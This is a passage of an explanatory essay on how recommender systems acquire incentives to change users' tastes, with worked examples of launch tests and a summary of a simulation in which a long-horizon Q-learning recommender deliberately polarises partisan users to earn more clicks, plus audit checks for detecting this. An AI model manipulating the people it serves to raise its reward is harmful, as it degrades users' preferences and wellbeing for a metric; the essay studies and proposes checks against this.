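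Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuitable because the copies had developed different audiences, so a learner that did well with one audience might do badly with the next. They stress that the simulation was built so that users changed even without the outer loop. The pattern also held only if the mix of users changed faster than individual interests and the initial audience was fairly even.

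### Launch decisions as an outer loop

A company that tests several versions of a recommender and keeps the best one is also running an outer loop. In the model of broad and narrow tastes at (0.5, 0.9), suppose all users start broad. Version A has learned the response rates correctly and shows broad users balanced items, which earn 0.6 a day. Version B overestimates the appeal of sensational items and shows them to everyone.

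On the first day B earns only 0.5 per user. But each day a fifth of its remaining broad users become narrow and then respond at a rate of 0.9. On day t its average reward is

0.9 − 0.4 × 0.8^(t−1),

which is above 0.6 from the third day on. B's total overtakes A's on day four. Over 28 days B averages 0.83 a day, 38% more than A, so a company that judged the versions by a four-week test would launch B. Neither version had an incentive to narrow anyone's tastes during training. B did so because of an error, and the test rewarded the result.

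#### What companies are known to do

Companies do choose models by their later results. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) explains that technology companies base launch decisions on estimated effects on outcomes such as long-term retention, which may take 30 to 90 days to measure. In its example, a streaming service tests a recommendation algorithm by 90-day retention and reviews the test in the fourth month. By then, only about a third of the users have been in the test for 90 days, though first-week engagement is available for all of them.

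A company that bases a decision on early engagement isn't necessarily being myopic. If it chose this measure because early engagement predicts retention, it is still selecting for retention, though less accurately.

A longer-term gain also doesn't have to come from changing users. In Spotify's test of its 60-day reward, Zhang and colleagues found that recommendations of recent podcasts led to more listening over the following 60 days, although the number of such recommendations users saw did not change. They attribute this to the system identifying the shows that kept listeners and recommending those more often, which could happen without any change in listeners' tastes.

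Selecting for later behaviour can also protect users, as when Google measured ad blindness and cut its ads.

It is well documented that companies judge models over weeks or months, and that people's behaviour can change over that time. The claim that such tests have led companies to launch recommenders *because* they changed users for the worse is an inference from simulations and examples like A and B. Krueger and colleagues claim that hidden incentives could contribute to filter bubbles or fake news, but not that they are the main cause.

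#### How strong the selection is

This may not matter much, because a company compares few versions and waits weeks for each result. Population-based training revealed the incentives in the prisoner's dilemma only when populations were large enough and intervals short enough. Also, most differences between versions in a real test probably come from how well they match items to users.

Suppose each new version differs from the current one in two independent ways, how well it matches items to users and how much it changes users so that they engage more. Let the effects on retention have standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. If the company makes two new versions each time and launches the one with better retention, the average gain per launch is

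- 0.56 × 1²/√(1² + 0.2²) = 0.55 from better matching, and
- 0.56 × 0.2²/√(1² + 0.2²) = 0.02 from changing users.

Random error in the tests would make both gains smaller. But the second gain accumulates if each round starts from the last winner. After 100 launches it would be about 2.2, or eleven times the typical difference between versions in this respect. So this kind of selection has little effect in any one decision but could matter over years, unless the company also measures the harm and rejects versions that cause it.

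### User tampering by long-horizon recommenders

Training directly on the long-run total can find forms of influence that selection would probably miss. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a simulated recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing posts from the opposing side raises the probability that partisan users click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule is loosely based on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

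A Q-learning recommender trained to maximise clicks over the whole sequence spent roughly the first quarter of it identifying left-wing users' politics. It then showed these users mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which polarised them. In the second half it showed them mainly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on partisan users it had not been trained on. With centrists, whose responses it could not change in this way, it mostly followed their initial preferences.

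For the most left-wing user in training, the initial click rates were 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for each of the others. A greedy recommender that knew these rates would show left-wing posts throughout and get 12 clicks on average, without polarising the user. Suppose instead that k right-wing posts are enough to raise the left-wing rate to 75%. Showing those first would earn

0.1k + 0.75 (30 − k),

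which is more than 12 for any k up to 16. Planning for the whole sequence can therefore justify many recommendations that look bad at the time.

A company choosing among greedy recommenders would probably not find this strategy, because few versions would show users what they like least for a quarter of the sequence. It could more easily find version B, because users' immediate response rate to its sensational items was close to their rate for balanced ones. This supports the view that selection is weaker than direct long-horizon training.

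Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as *exploiting* user tampering if its policy differs in some state from the one that the same training would have produced had recommendations not affected users' preferences. By this definition, a greedy system that polarises users as a side effect need not be tampering with them.

In the simulation, a simple baseline earned about as much as the long-horizon recommender. The baseline chose sources at random for the first third of the sequence and then stayed with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans found it worrying that training kept converging on the polarising strategy when this baseline did nearly as well. But the baseline's random phase also polarised some users, so the comparison doesn't show how much a recommender could earn without polarising anyone.

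They acknowledge that their environment is far simpler than a real platform. They also used a basic form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to find the best policy in such a small problem, but the deep-learning versions used in industry lack this guarantee. The simulation therefore shows what long-horizon training can learn when influencing users increases reward, but not how often such training learns it in practice.

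One suggested remedy is to combine several models, using long-horizon training for the interests of creators and society but not for user engagement. This would remove the direct incentive to change users' tastes, but a model that maximised a creator's future audience could still gain from changing them.

### Checking a particular system

A company or an outside auditor could use several checks to find out whether a system is myopic in effect.

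- List every measure that affects which model people eventually see, including those used for tuning and launch decisions, and record how long after a recommendation each one counts responses. A measure of 30-day retention anywhere on the list means that the process as a whole isn't myopic.
- Run the whole process, including tuning and selection, on tests like the prisoner's dilemma. Learning to cooperate would show that the process can reveal hidden incentives. Passing would be weaker evidence, since a real service offers many more ways to influence people.
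- Train the same system in two simulations, one in which recommendations change users and one in which they don't. If the resulting policies differ, the system's behaviour depends on its ability to change users. This follows Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition but requires a realistic model of users.
- Include everyone originally assigned to a test, even those who leave. Suppose half the users respond at a rate of 0.4 and the other half at 0.8. If the first half leave, the average among active users rises from 0.6 to 0.8, while the average over everyone assigned falls to 0.4.
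- Give a new version for one day to users who normally get the old one, as Google did with ads, and compare them with people who have had the new version for weeks. After four weeks, version B earns 0.90 from its long-term users but only 0.50 from the one-day group. The old version earns 0.60, so B's advantage comes entirely from having changed its users.
- Look back over past launches to see whether the winning versions changed users more than the losing ones. One small difference would mean little, but a consistent pattern over many launches would be evidence of selection for influence.
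- Monitor the data for changes caused by the model's own predictions, which is the subject of *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024). A small group of users with randomly chosen recommendations would help to separate these from changes that would have happened anyway.

The one-day comparison needs users the service has not already changed. If the old version has narrowed most people's tastes, B may do well even on its first day with them. New users would be a better comparison group, but they may differ from long-standing users in other ways.
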